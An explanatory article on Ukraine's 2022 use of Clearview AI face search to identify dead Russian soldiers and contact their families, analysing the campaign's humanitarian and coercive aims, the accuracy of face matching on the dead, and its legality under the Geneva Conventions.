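# When one AI output both helps people and coerces them

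## What it means for one AI output to help and coerce

Some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) help the people they reach and put pressure on them in the same act. In the spring of 2022, during the war in Ukraine, for example, a stranger wrote to a Russian mother that her son was dead and attached a photograph of a man's body in the dirt. She answered that it was not him. The stranger then sent a picture of a gloved hand holding the soldier's military documents, according to a *Washington Post* passage reproduced in the blog post *Ukraine using ClearviewAI facial recognition to identify Russian war dead*. The mother wrote back, "Do you want me to die?" and "I already don't live," according to Newser's *Ukraine IDs Russian Bodies, Contacts Soldiers' Mothers*, which quotes the same report.

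The message was part of a Ukrainian campaign that used face search (comparing one photograph with a large collection of faces to find who it shows) to identify dead Russian soldiers and write to their families. Many of those families had heard nothing from their own side. *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers' Families Get Answers From the Enemy* (Latypova, 2022) describes relatives who found a photo of a dead man in Bucha who looked very like Amir Shaikenov, a soldier in an elite Russian unit, and who hoped for a while that it was fake. A notice ended that kind of waiting and was a first step towards getting the body back. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's vice prime minister, told Reuters that officials wrote to relatives as "a courtesy to the mothers" and so that they could collect the remains (*Ukraine uses AI to identify slain Russian soldiers*, Free Malaysia Today, 2022). The senders also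 wanted the mother to turn against the war. The IT Army, a volunteer hacker force that takes direction from the Ukrainian government, released a video in which it claimed that Russian mothers had stopped the first Chechen war and implored Russians to stop killing their children (*Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers*, The Week).

A dual-intent deployment is a use of an AI system in which the same output serves a humanitarian and a coercive purpose at once. The output is what the system produces, such as a face match, a map, a forecast or a text, not what people then do with it. The intent belongs to whoever deploys the system. The company that built it may share both purposes, one or neither.

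### Dual use, pretexts and side effects

A dual-use technology can serve either good or harmful ends, usually in different hands or at different times. According to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that lay behind weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses. People have since stretched it to cover almost any benign tool with a harmful second use. In an example from *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), a simulation of the crowd at a large event can show emergency planners where an evacuation would fail, but it can also show an attacker where to do the most damage. Most of the problem would be solved if the developer could reliably tell the planner from the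 attacker.

Screening customers is much less effective for a dual-intent deployment, because the same customer uses one message both to help and to coerce. Face recognition can be used with a single intent or with both. A 2025 CNN report, which Egypt Independent carried, describes a team of four in Kyiv who search images from Russian Telegram channels for captured Ukrainian soldiers and tell the family when they find a match. Their only purpose is to help, but the same kind of tool was used on the Russian dead both to help and to coerce.

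The Ukrainian notices gave soldiers' families news that they could not easily get elsewhere, whereas a humanitarian pretext, such as a text that promises a mother news of her missing son but carries spyware, offers no real help. Fedorov told Reuters that families had claimed a "high" percentage of the soldiers whom the software recognised, though he gave no figure and Reuters could not confirm it. In *Complex Questions as Face Recognition Tech Joins Ukraine War* (Melvin, 2022), law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that many families still do not know what happened to soldiers who never came back, even long after wars end.

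A side effect is a harm that nobody wanted. Boulanin and colleagues mention the recommender algorithms of social media, which did what their designers asked of them and also made political polarisation worse. A Red Cross letter with the same news would grieve the same mother, and might well sour her on the war, but the Red Cross would lose nothing if she took it calmly and kept her opinions. Ukraine would have lost half of what it was after. (The doctrine of double effect, an old moral rule about harms that a person intends and harms that he only foresees, turns on this difference.)

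Intent is often hard to prove, but in this case a minister stated it, though how much of it he stated depended on where he was speaking. He told Reuters about courtesy, so anyone who read only that interview would have thought the whole campaign was humanitarian. On Telegram that same week, he wrote of both informing friends and relatives and destroying the "myth" of a "special operation", as quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial intelligence will help inform relatives of the deceased russians in Ukraine*. By May he was telling CNN "There are two goals", listing the fight against Russian propaganda first and the recovery of bodies second, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers*.

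### Whether a death notice can coerce

The word "coercive" needs more care, since on some accounts the death notice coerces nobody. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them, as when a leaflet describes the harm a war has done and argues for ending it. Manipulation bypasses her judgment by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness she does not notice. Someone who shouts a false warning of a gas leak to clear a room manipulates the people in it. A threat ties a bad consequence to something she might do, as in "If you touch that, I'll slug you", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. A robber who threatens "your money or your life"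 coerces his victim when she hands over the money to save herself.

Most modern work on the subject starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that Scott Anderson gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person coerces another when he wants to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, and she holds back partly for that reason. Whether a proposal is a threat then depends on what "worse off" is compared with, which Nozick called the baseline. The robber's proposal is a threat because a passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm. A salesman who withholds a holiday until he is paid is only making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays free.

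Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on whether it is compared with what normally happens or with what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some act. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, the usual course of events, because the slave stands to gain, but it is a threat relative to the moral baseline, the course of events that morality requires. Nozick applied whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, in which he is not beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

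Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book Anderson treats as the starting point for later scholarship, made moral judgment part of the test for coercion. On his view, a proposal threatens someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, often because it would violate her rights. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. His earlier article *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* (1983) had already paired pressure with wrongfulness by contrasting two hard choices. A gunman wrongs his victim by putting her under extreme pressure. A patient who sues for $1 million over medical malpractice, and is offered $200,000 now or a long trial, may also feel that he has no choice. But the defendant does not wrong him by making the offer, so if he accepts, his agreement is voluntary.

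The death notice is not a plain threat under either account, because the soldier is already dead and nothing his mother does will change that. One could read a condition into the IT Army's appeal, since more sons will die if the war goes on and Ukraine's army will be the one to kill them. A university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), discusses a case with the same structure, in which an employer would rather close than deal with a union and honestly says so in order to sway the vote. On Nozick's reasoning this is a warning, because the employer would close anyway and only the announcement is meant to influence anyone. The handout marks the case as disputed, and critics can fairly reply that the difference between a warning and a threat seems small once the speaker is trying to influence the listener. Ukraine would have gone on fighting whether or not any mother heard about it, so whether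 its notices are warnings or threats is open to the same dispute.

How a mother is told of her son's death matters under Wertheimer's test. She has a strong claim to know that he is dead, so telling her does not leave her worse off than she ought to be, whereas keeping it from her would. Sending her an unsolicited photograph of his corpse is harder to defend on that basis. On Wertheimer's view, the message would have been coercive if it had said that Ukraine would return the body in exchange for her speaking at a protest, at least if she was desperate enough to have no real choice. As in Nozick's slave case, this proposal would be an offer compared with the silence that many Russian families met, but a threat compared with what they had a right to. Fedorov described no such condition, and relatives could claim a body through an online form.

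Some philosophers also count pressure without a threat as coercion. For Joel Feinberg, coercion depends on the psychological pressure a person experiences and how harmful she considers her alternatives. Researchers in El Paso fitted supermarket trolleys with mirrors to make shoppers more aware of their weight, and Kiener reports an argument that the shame could cause obese shoppers enough distress to make the mirrors coercive. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 of "the moral coercion of public opinion". In this broader sense, coercion is pressure that works by making a person's alternatives worse or by exploiting fear or grief, rather than by giving reasons. This is the sense that fits dual-intent deployments.

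The broad definition risks counting too much as coercion. Anderson finds it troubling that Feinberg's account treats very tempting offers as coercion, and that it would let a person with a dire fear of being patted on the back claim that a pat had coerced him. A definition that mentions grief could likewise cover all bad news, but this one is limited to cases where the sender plans to use the grief. Someone who prefers the narrow definition can call the notices manipulation instead. That changes little, since a developer would still have to decide whether to supply the match.

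Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion has to succeed. Nozick thought it does. By Fedorov's account, most of the families who replied did so with rage, so on Nozick's view the campaign would have coerced few of them. Grant Lamond and others treat coercion as something the coercer does, whether or not it works. Lamond's view is more useful to a developer, who has to judge a use before anyone knows how the families will respond.

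### True messages in psychological operations

A psychological operation is planned communication, true or false, by a state or armed force that aims to change the feelings or behaviour of a foreign audience. In The Washington Post's *Ukraine is scanning faces of dead Russians, then contacting the mothers*, Stephanie Hare, a surveillance researcher in London, called contacting the dead soldiers' parents "classic psychological warfare". Akin and Dufalla, in *The Moral Ambiguity of Using New Technologies in Identifying the Dead*, accept that Ukraine was obliged to notify next of kin but still describe its policy as "instrumentalizing grief". Neither criticism depends on the messages being false.

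Much of the messages' force came from their truth. In March 2022 the Kremlin's last official toll stood at just under 500 dead, while NATO officials reportedly put the number of Russian troops killed, wounded, missing or otherwise out of action at up to 40,000, according to Melvin. Losses on this scale are a good reason to oppose the war, so the notices were partly honest persuasion. The picture of the corpse worked differently. Akin and Dufalla would let senders show names and identification numbers, but see little reason to show families brutalised bodies. Their proposal suggests that a sender can partly separate helping families from coercing them by choosing what a message includes, even though the face match behind it serves both purposes.

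Both purposes also depend on a correct match, but the help depends on it more. If face recognition links a dead man's photograph to the wrong person, the output no longer helps but still applies pressure. A mother mourns a son who is alive, while the dead man's family still knows nothing. This can happen even if no one in the operation lies.

### From the output to the recipient

A face match reaches a dead soldier's mother only after people decide to act on it and send her a message. The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022) describes one case. On 21 March 2022 Ukraine's national police obtained photographs of two dead Russian soldiers, one of whom had no identifying patches on his uniform. Officials ran his face through the app of Clearview AI, an American face search company. The app's output was a set of pictures of a similar-looking 33-year-old man from Ulyanovsk, posing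 in a paratrooper's uniform on the Russian social network Odnoklassniki. Someone judged the resemblance good enough to act on, and officials tried to reach the man's relatives but got no response.

A developer sees less at each successive link. Clearview could count accounts and searches. Less than a month after its offer to Ukraine, it had created more than 200 accounts at five government agencies, whose staff had run more than 5,000 searches. It could also choose whom to admit and what to teach them, and its employees held training calls with new users, the Post reported. It could only advise on the decision that followed a search. Clearview says that a match should be no more than a starting point for an investigation, but a count of searches does not show whether an officer went on to check a tattoo or a document. The messages to families were outside its product. Officials wrote to families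 over social media, and the digital ministry planned automatic calls to relatives through customer-service software meant for Diia, a Ukrainian government app. A search company also has no ordinary way to learn how the recipient took the news. The developer of a language model is better placed, because the output may be the message itself and the user's request may state both purposes.

Makers similarly have limited control over how their products are used. The drone maker DJI has declared its opposition to any weaponisation of its products, but armed forces have used them on a massive scale, as Boulanin and colleagues note. A face search service has more control than a drone maker because its owner can close an account. The owner of PimEyes, another such service, barred Russian customers after the invasion. But users may find ways around a cutoff. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat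 told the Times that, with sanctions about to end his access to the Russian service FindClone, he was trying to renew it with the bank card of a friend in Kyrgyzstan. Closing an account also ends its helpful uses along with its coercive ones. It would have stopped both the pressure on Russian families and the news of their dead.

Divided control also makes it unclear who is responsible. Luo and colleagues observe that when a simulation shapes public policy, the developer, the body that commissioned it and the policymaker each blame the others, and the people affected cannot find out who decided.

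Developers try to control the later links with a usage policy, their contractual rules on what customers may do with a system. These rules often classify uses by the user's purpose, which works well enough when the user has only one purpose. A policy that allowed tracing missing persons and banned psychological operations would both permit and forbid the search that found the man from Ulyanovsk.

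## Ukraine's use of face search to identify Russian dead and write to their families

In the first days of the invasion, Clearview AI's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, saw videos of captured Russian soldiers whom Russia dismissed as actors, and thought face search could identify them. He wrote to the Ukrainian government to offer free access and training. Lee Wolosky, a lawyer and former diplomat on the company's advisory board, offered to pass on the message. According to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI’s facial recognition during war* (2022), Ton-That proposed that Ukraine use the tool to identify the dead, reunite refugees with their families, uncover Russian operatives and debunk false posts about the war. Reuters did not mention any proposal to write to the families of dead Russian soldiers.

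The defence ministry started using Clearview on 12 March 2022. Ton-That told Reuters that he did not know exactly what the ministry was using it for, but Ukrainian officials were soon trying it on corpses. *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* (Bergengruen, 2023) describes a training session for 85 members of the National Police, about two weeks after the first demonstration. Halfway through, one of them shared his screen to show that he had already identified two dead Russian soldiers. The defence ministry ran its own test on dead men's faces and was "pleasantly surprised" to get links to their social media accounts, according to emails that Clearview shared with The Washington Post. On 23 March, Fedorov announced on Telegram that Ukraine was using artificial intelligence to find dead soldiers' profiles and tell their relatives. He did not name the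 product, but his ministry later confirmed to Forbes that it was Clearview, according to Proto Thema's *Ukraine starts using facial recognition to identify dead Russians, tell their relatives* (2022).

By mid-April, more than 340 officials at five agencies could run searches at any time. The Post reported that officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers in the first 50 days of the war. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) misreported this as more than 8,600 soldiers killed in the invasion. The searches included living prisoners, and officials may have run several on the same man.

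By November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using Clearview. Bergengruen reports that they credited it with helping to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials who had taken part in the invasion, and the company counted at least 350,000 searches over 20 months. If each search concerned a different person, about two in three produced a name, which would be a high rate for wartime photographs. The totals come with no count of confirmed names, and they cover much more than identifying the dead. Officials also used Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints and to build war crimes cases, and prosecutors used it to find 198 Ukrainian children who had been taken to Russia or Russian-held territory.

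At first Ukraine did not use the software on its own dead. Fedorov said this in the Reuters interview but gave no reason (Dave, 2022, *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*). A likely reason is that a state can get fingerprints and DNA for its own citizens but, as Ton-That told Bergengruen, "you don't have a database of your enemies." According to a later interview with Ton-That, The Record's *At war with facial recognition*, investigators were identifying Ukrainian as well as Russian dead.

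Much less is public about the years since, and there seems to be no later count of Ukrainian users or searches. In June 2025 the interior ministry reported that its experts had identified at least 20 Russian soldiers among the bodies that Russia had handed over that year. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine appeals for Russian DNA donations abroad to identify mistakenly transferred bodies* (2025) lists evidence they used, including uniforms, identity discs, bank cards, tattoos, scars, facial features, fingerprints and teeth. It doesn't mention any software, so it is unclear whether they also ran a face search. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. Such a tool could make it faster to find a dead soldier's mother online from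 a photo of his face, though no public evidence connects it with Ukraine.

### How a photograph becomes a name

A face search begins with a photograph, here of a dead man. Software finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs until two pictures of one person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues (2020), in *Subclass Contrastive Loss for Injured Face Recognition*, for instance, penalise their network whenever two pictures of the same person end up far apart, and whenever pictures of two different people end up closer than a set margin. They measure how far apart two templates a and b are with the ordinary formula for distance, stretched from two or three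 dimensions to n:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

The system compares the dead man's template with those in a stored collection and ranks the results, nearest first. Clearview built its collection by scraping, or copying photographs in bulk from public web pages. In March 2022 it held more than 10 billion images, over 2 billion of them from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The BBC's *How facial recognition is identifying the dead in Ukraine* explains that a soldier without an account could still be in the collection if a friend had uploaded a photograph of him or he appeared in the background of a stranger's picture.

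Some face in the collection will always be the nearest, even if the dead man is not there. Developers therefore set a maximum distance, called a threshold, and the system reports only the faces within it. A higher threshold lets in more strangers, and a lower one misses more of the men who are in the collection, especially when the photograph is bad.

The size of the collection makes the threshold matter a great deal. Take an illustrative example, with error rates chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured on Clearview. Suppose that the system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That sounds excellent, but the expected number of wrong candidates is the number of images multiplied by the error rate:

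2,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,000

At one false match per billion comparisons, the same search yields about two wrong candidates, compared with 2,000 at one per million. Those 2,000 are images and might show far fewer people, since anyone who resembles the dead man may have posted dozens of pictures. The number of wrong candidates also grows with the collection. The title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* refers to 60 billion faces, and a search of a collection that size would yield about 60,000 wrong candidates at one false match per million comparisons, or 60 at one per billion.

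Clearview puts its accuracy at 99.85%, according to Bergengruen. That figure is hard to apply to a morgue or a battlefield without knowing how large the test collection was, how good the photographs were, and whether everyone pictured was in the collection. Even a very accurate system needs someone to check its candidate matches.

The BBC describes how Ukrainian authorities used Clearview and a tattoo to put a name to a dead man they had found in Kharkiv. He was in boxer shorts and had head injuries and a tattoo on his left shoulder. The authorities held up his head, photographed his face and ran the picture through Clearview, which returned several pictures of someone who looked very similar. In one of them, he was shirtless and had a tattoo of the same design on his left shoulder.

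The tattoo was stronger evidence than a second look at the face would have been. The software had already picked the candidates because their faces looked similar, so a person who sees the same resemblance learns little. A tattoo or a document is separate evidence, and Ton-That told The Record that Clearview taught people to check for it in training.

People also make mistakes when comparing faces. In a correction to their study *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification*, Wilkinson, Pizzolato and colleagues (2024) report that examiners comparing dead faces with photographs from life were right 91.7% of the time. The examiners wrongly accepted 6.9% of the pairs that showed different people. At that rate, a checker who compared 2,000 wrong candidates by face alone would accept about 138 of them, and a checker who compared two would have roughly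 a one in seven chance of accepting at least one. The true risk could well be higher, because a search engine selects lookalikes.

### Injured and dead faces

In his letter Ton-That claimed that Clearview worked "effectively regardless of facial damage", though Melvin noted that AFP could not verify this. Leonid Tymchenko, a Ukrainian deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that the software often identified men from grainy pictures in which their eyes were closed or their faces partly burned. The National Police told Clearview that a photograph of a body with a caved-in head had led to the profile of a 32-year-old man. These reports come from satisfied users of a free product, and nobody has published the failures.

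Controlled tests are less encouraging. Majumdar and colleagues collected photographs of 100 people with and without real injuries from sport, accidents and violence, and tried four existing face recognition models on them. In each test, the models searched among 30 people, with one uninjured picture of each. The best model put the right person first only 25% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing, and searching billions of images is much harder than searching 30 people. Extra training on injured faces raised the figure to 37%. The models are old by now, and Clearview's was probably much better in 2022, so the test is better evidence of how much injuries hinder face recognition than of how often Ukraine got it wrong.

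Decay also makes faces harder to recognise. In *Effects of Postmortem Decomposition on Face Recognition*, Cornett, Bolme and colleagues photographed the faces of 42 donated bodies day by day as they lay outdoors at a research site in Tennessee. Modern algorithms easily recognised people who had died recently and had no facial damage, and the better ones still did well when decomposition was severe but the features were intact. Performance fell quickly once features were missing, and every algorithm failed on the most deformed faces.

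Ukraine's task was harder in one respect, because officials had to match a corpse to a VKontakte photograph of the man alive and smiling, whereas Cornett and colleagues compared later photographs of a corpse with earlier ones. One algorithm in the study, with a threshold set on pictures of living people, produced many more false matches than expected, apparently because it treated similar discolouration and slack expressions as signs of identity. The false match rate in the worked example above is therefore unlikely to hold for photographs of the dead.

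Forensic specialists were cautious for much the same reasons. Richard Bassed, who heads forensic medicine at Monash University in Australia, told Reuters that clouded eyes and injured, expressionless faces could make the method unreliable. The US military's medical examiners said they had not adopted it, because forensic scientists did not generally accept it. Sarah Ashbridge, an expert on recovering dead soldiers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Latypova that decomposition could cause a "significant percentage of wrong identifications", and that mistakes could become more common in the summer heat.

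No confirmed false match from the campaign seems to be public, but that is weak reassurance, since a Russian family that received a wrong notice would have had little reason to announce it. Latypova describes a false alarm that involved no software. A Ukrainian woman found a soldier's phone book in a town the Russians had just left and called his mother. The family feared for several days that he was dead and that they would never get his body back, but he had only lost the book in a retreat.

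### What officials said the messages were for

Ukrainian officials explained the messages several times in 2022. Fedorov did so in an interview on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* on 13 May, and his ministry also gave an account to The Record.

| Who spoke, and where | Purpose towards the families | Purpose towards Russian opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov to Reuters, March 2022 (Dave) | "a courtesy to the mothers"; families can collect the bodies | None mentioned |
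| Fedorov on Telegram, March 2022 (The New York Times) | Relatives learn of the death | To "dispel the myth of a 'special operation'" in which nobody dies |
| IT Army video, April 2022 (The Week) | Relatives learn of the death | An appeal to Russians to stop killing their children |
| Fedorov to CNN, May 2022 | A chance to pick up the bodies | To show Russians a real war and counter propaganda |
| Digital ministry to The Record | Families can travel to Ukraine for the bodies | To give Russians a taste of the war's true cost |

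Every account except the Reuters interview treats the humanitarian and propaganda purposes as parts of one plan, and CNN's correspondent, Sara Sidner, said officials were taking this two-pronged approach with every person they identified. It therefore seems unlikely that one ministry ran a humanitarian service and somebody else added the propaganda.

The interior ministry tried a different way of combining the purposes. It set up a website called Poter.net, from the Russian for "no losses", with a searchable list of dead soldiers whom Clearview had helped to identify. By 13 November 2023 it named more than 71,000 Russians. Bergengruen describes the site as an answer to Russian denials of heavy casualties and as a place where families could find their dead. It still served both ends, but a mother had to go and look for her son there, and could decide when she was ready to. (The same ministry's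 "Look for Your Own" database had an exclusively humanitarian function, according to its manager, Viktor Andrusiv.)

Ukrainian officials were still combining the two purposes in 2025. Babel's *DNA will be collected from relatives of Russian fighters abroad* reports that Kyiv planned to publish evidence about the bodies of Russian soldiers that Russia had handed over as Ukrainian. Russians would see how their state treated its soldiers, and some might recognise a relative by a tattoo or personal belongings.

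### The ministries and the IT Army

Two groups wrote to Russian families, and news reports often treat them as one. One was officials with Clearview accounts. The other was the IT Army, a volunteer group that described its own procedure in a video. After someone photographs a body, AI searches for the dead man's social media accounts and those of friends or relatives who appear in pictures with him. The volunteers then tell someone close to him that he has died and attach a photograph of the corpse. They said they had done this for 582 of the dead.

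The total of 582 is the IT Army's own figure. In a post about the legal rules on identifying the dead, the IFHV, a German institute for the law of armed conflict, calls the published evidence for the IT Army's messages unconfirmed. It is also uncertain which software the volunteers used. The program in their video resembled Clearview, but Ton-That told The Record that the company had given no one in the IT Army access directly, and suggested that someone might have shared a screenshot. In May, a month after the volunteers announced their total, Fedorov gave CNN a figure of about 300 cases. He and the volunteers were presumably counting different things. The two figures can't simply be added, because some families may have heard from both the government and the volunteers.

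When Sidner asked Fedorov why his side sent often gruesome photographs of dead soldiers to families in Russia, he did not deny it and answered with his two goals. She also asked whether the ministry felt any guilt or concern about the pictures, and the reply was no, because the soldiers had come to kill Ukrainians and had made their choice. Ton-That, however, came close to saying that the officials had been tactful and only the volunteers had sent pictures of corpses, which would be convenient for Clearview. He told The Record that the policy of the National Police and all other users was to tell families "in a humane way", and that officials had assured him the IT Army's approach was not their procedure.

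Other senders are harder to identify. Latypova describes the case of Artysh Namchal, a soldier from Siberia who owned a recording studio. Accounts apparently run by Ukrainians wrote to people on his friends list, saying that they were on a "family-finding mission" and that dead soldiers "clearly do not exist" for the Russian authorities. They also shared a picture that they said showed his body, though The Moscow Times could not confirm that he was dead. Under a photograph of Namchal with his family, another account wrote that he should have gone on living instead of going to Ukraine to kill Ukrainians. It is unclear whether the people behind these accounts belonged to the IT Army or whether anyone had used face search.

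### Whether the messages changed anyone's mind

According to the Post, Ukrainians championed face search as a brutal but effective way to stir up dissent in Russia, discourage other fighters and shorten the war. Stephanie Hare, the researcher who called it psychological warfare, doubted that the messages were working and asked whether mothers were instead concluding that the Ukrainians were lawless and cruel. If Russian soldiers had done this to Ukrainian mothers, she said, people in the West might have called it barbaric. Another expert told the Post that Russians had taken Ukraine's earlier displays of prisoners as humiliation by an enemy, not as welcome exposure to the truth.

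The main reply is that the families were being lied to, and there is good evidence that they were. By June 2022, Russia had not updated its death toll since 25 March. Independent outlets had by then used social media and local news to confirm more than 3,000 deaths, over twice the official figure, and the analyst Michael Kofman put the losses at about 10,000, according to Latypova. CNN reported that in May two journalists at a pro-Kremlin news site published articles accusing officials of lying to the relatives of men who died on a sunken warship, and that the articles disappeared almost immediately. However, Melvin mentions that local Russian media covered soldiers' deaths and funerals, and that officials told some families roughly where a soldier had died.

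This reply is a strong defence of telling the families, but not of sending them photographs. It also leaves open whether the messages turned anyone against the war. A family that has heard for months that Ukrainian reports are fake may not believe a Ukrainian stranger. The Kremlin responded to the campaign by saying there were "too many fakes coming out of Ukraine".

Fedorov supplied the only figures on how families reacted, telling CNN that 80% of the answers were hostile, with relatives threatening to come to Ukraine and kill the senders. Among the rest, some were grateful and some wanted to collect the body. These figures cover only the people who chose to answer, who may be unusual, so they may support the critics less than they appear to. Vasiliy Matenov, a Russian blogger who passed messages between the two sides, told Latypova that some families feared trouble with the authorities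 if they had any contact with Ukrainians, and that the military told others to do nothing. Like many families in this position, Namchal's relatives apparently never replied. It was safe to send the enemy an angry message from Russia but might not have been safe to send a grateful one, so the replies probably overstate the anger. They also don't show what relatives thought of the war months later.

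The one account of a changed feeling comes from the mother of the soldier who lost his phone book. She said that after the experience her family's hatred of the Russian government had "only gotten stronger". But the family had opposed the war from the start, and the Ukrainian who called her was a kind woman who promised to bury her son properly if she found his body, so the case at most supports writing to families gently.

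Tymchenko told Bergengruen that Russian troops began wearing masks even in summer heat because they knew Ukraine could identify them. That would be a change in behaviour, but by his account they feared being unable to travel to normal countries after the war, which has little to do with letters to their mothers.

The IT Army had the first Chechen war in mind as a precedent, claiming that Russian mothers stopped it. That war, fought from 1994 to 1996, was unpopular in Russia, but Russian media were much freer then, and mothers who learned of a death could find each other and be heard. Women who received photographs on VKontakte in 2022 were mostly isolated.

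No published poll or study seems to have measured how the messages affected Russian opinion. RAND, an American research organisation, judged Ukraine's information efforts at home largely successful, but those were meant to protect a sympathetic audience, Ukrainians, from Russian disinformation. A national survey in Russia would hardly detect the effect of a campaign this small. If each of the IT Army's 582 families had told ten people, fewer than 6,500 Russians would have known, in a country of more than 140 million. A proper test would compare bereaved families who received a message with similar families who heard nothing from Ukraine, and ask both about the war. That would be very hard to do in wartime Russia, where an honest answer could put the family at risk.

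## Whether the law of war allowed the messages to families

Whatever effect the messages had on Russian opinion, Ukraine also had to follow the law of war, which has detailed rules on enemy dead. The main ones are in the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which covers wounded and dead soldiers, the Third Convention, on prisoners of war, and Additional Protocol I of 1977. Customary law adds rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as law. None of this law treats the campaign as a single act. Separate rules govern identifying a dead man, publishing his photograph and writing to his family, so Ukraine could obey one and break another. (The ban on terrorising civilians concerns violence and threats of violence, and a death notice contains neither.)

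Two legal analyses reached different conclusions about the messages. Major William Biggerstaff, who teaches the law of armed conflict at the US Naval War College, wrote for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) and found at most an arguable technical breach. Jan-Phillip Graf and Jannik Neumann, researchers in Germany, argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *Between Accuracy and Dignity* (2022) that sending relatives pictures of corpses contradicted the Geneva system and violated the relatives' human rights. Neither analysis faulted the face search itself.

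### Identifying the dead

Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires a party to a war to search for the dead whenever circumstances permit, particularly after a battle, and to prevent anyone from despoiling the bodies. Article 16 requires it to record, as soon as possible, "any particulars which may assist" in identifying each one, including, if possible, surname, serial number, date of birth and cause of death. *Humanity after Life* (2025), a legal factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes identification as an "obligation of means". A state must do everything it can with the means it has, but failing to identify a body does not in itself break the law.

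The 1949 Convention does not mention face search, but Graf and Neumann argue that Article 16 allows it, because the Red Cross commentary treats the article's list of details to record as examples and advises states to record more rather than less. The commentaries explain the Conventions article by article. They do not bind states, but lawyers give them a lot of weight. Graf and Neumann also point to prisoners who cannot say who they are, whom the Third Convention requires a state to identify by "all possible means". The Red Cross legal division's *Note on the National Information Bureau* (2025) lists fingerprints and retinal scans among the methods for identifying such prisoners, and face search seems to be the same kind of method.

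Graf and Neumann suggest that states may even have a duty to use face recognition where they can. But because it produces false matches, they would use it alongside other evidence and not as a new "gold standard". The case for a duty is strongest when a man has no identity disc or papers and his enemy has no fingerprints to compare, and it is weak when his face is badly damaged.

They also overstate Article 33(4) of Additional Protocol I by citing it as an obligation to "search for, identify and recover the dead". It requires the two sides only to endeavour to agree on arrangements for teams to do this work. The relevant duty comes from Article 16 and from a customary rule that a party must record all available information before it disposes of a body.

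Some object that Clearview never asked the people in its photographs for permission. Graf and Neumann reply that, according to the commentary, states must make sure their data protection laws do not prevent them from complying with Article 16. This is a good answer for an official who photographs a corpse and files the picture, but it less clearly covers a private company that built its collection largely before the invasion and for other customers.

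Respect for the dead limits how a party may identify them. Courts have treated cutting off heads or hands for identification as a war crime, which military necessity cannot justify. Photographing a dead man's face is not comparable to such mutilation. A propaganda purpose does not make the search unlawful either, because a party has to identify enemy dead whatever its motive.

### Publishing the photographs

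Early in the war, the interior ministry's "Look for Your Own" Telegram channel posted gruesome photographs of dead soldiers' faces. According to Akin and Dufalla, such pictures were rare by mid-April 2022 and the channel had begun to blur them. Some critics of Ukraine's practice cited Article 13 of the Third Convention, which requires states to protect prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity".

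Biggerstaff replies that this article does not apply to a soldier who died in battle, because the Third Convention protects people who have "fallen into the power of the enemy" and he was never a prisoner. The Red Cross reads the ban broadly in other respects. *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths* (Santini, 2025) explains that the Red Cross's 2020 commentary applies the ban to identifiable pictures on the internet, even when nobody meant to insult the prisoner, and extends it equally to prisoners who have died. Similar photographs of two dead Russians could therefore fall under different rules if one of the men had surrendered before he died.

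Akin and Dufalla suggest that close-up pictures on social media might still break a 1977 rule against exposing the dead to public curiosity. They presumably mean Article 34 of Additional Protocol I, which requires respect for remains but does not mention public curiosity. The phrase comes from the Red Cross commentary on the article, where it concerns keeping bodies in a suitable place before burial. One could extend that to photographs, but that commentary does not explicitly mention them.

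Customary law requires parties to treat the dead with respect, to refrain from mutilating them and to take all possible measures to prevent despoiling. Biggerstaff infers from such specific prohibitions that only severe acts breach the duty of respect, and that taking a photograph is usually not a breach in itself, even if the photograph records one. His example is Eddie Gallagher, a US Navy chief petty officer who posed with the body of a fighter and sent a friend one of the pictures. Gallagher was acquitted of murder but convicted of posing with the body, and Biggerstaff considers the posing to be the crime. He also cites the US government's release of photographs of Saddam Hussein's dead sons in 2003 to convince sceptics that they were dead. That case resembles Ukraine's, because the release was part of an effort to get Iraqis to cooperate with American forces. But his examples are all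 American, and one state's practice is weak evidence for a custom that binds every state.

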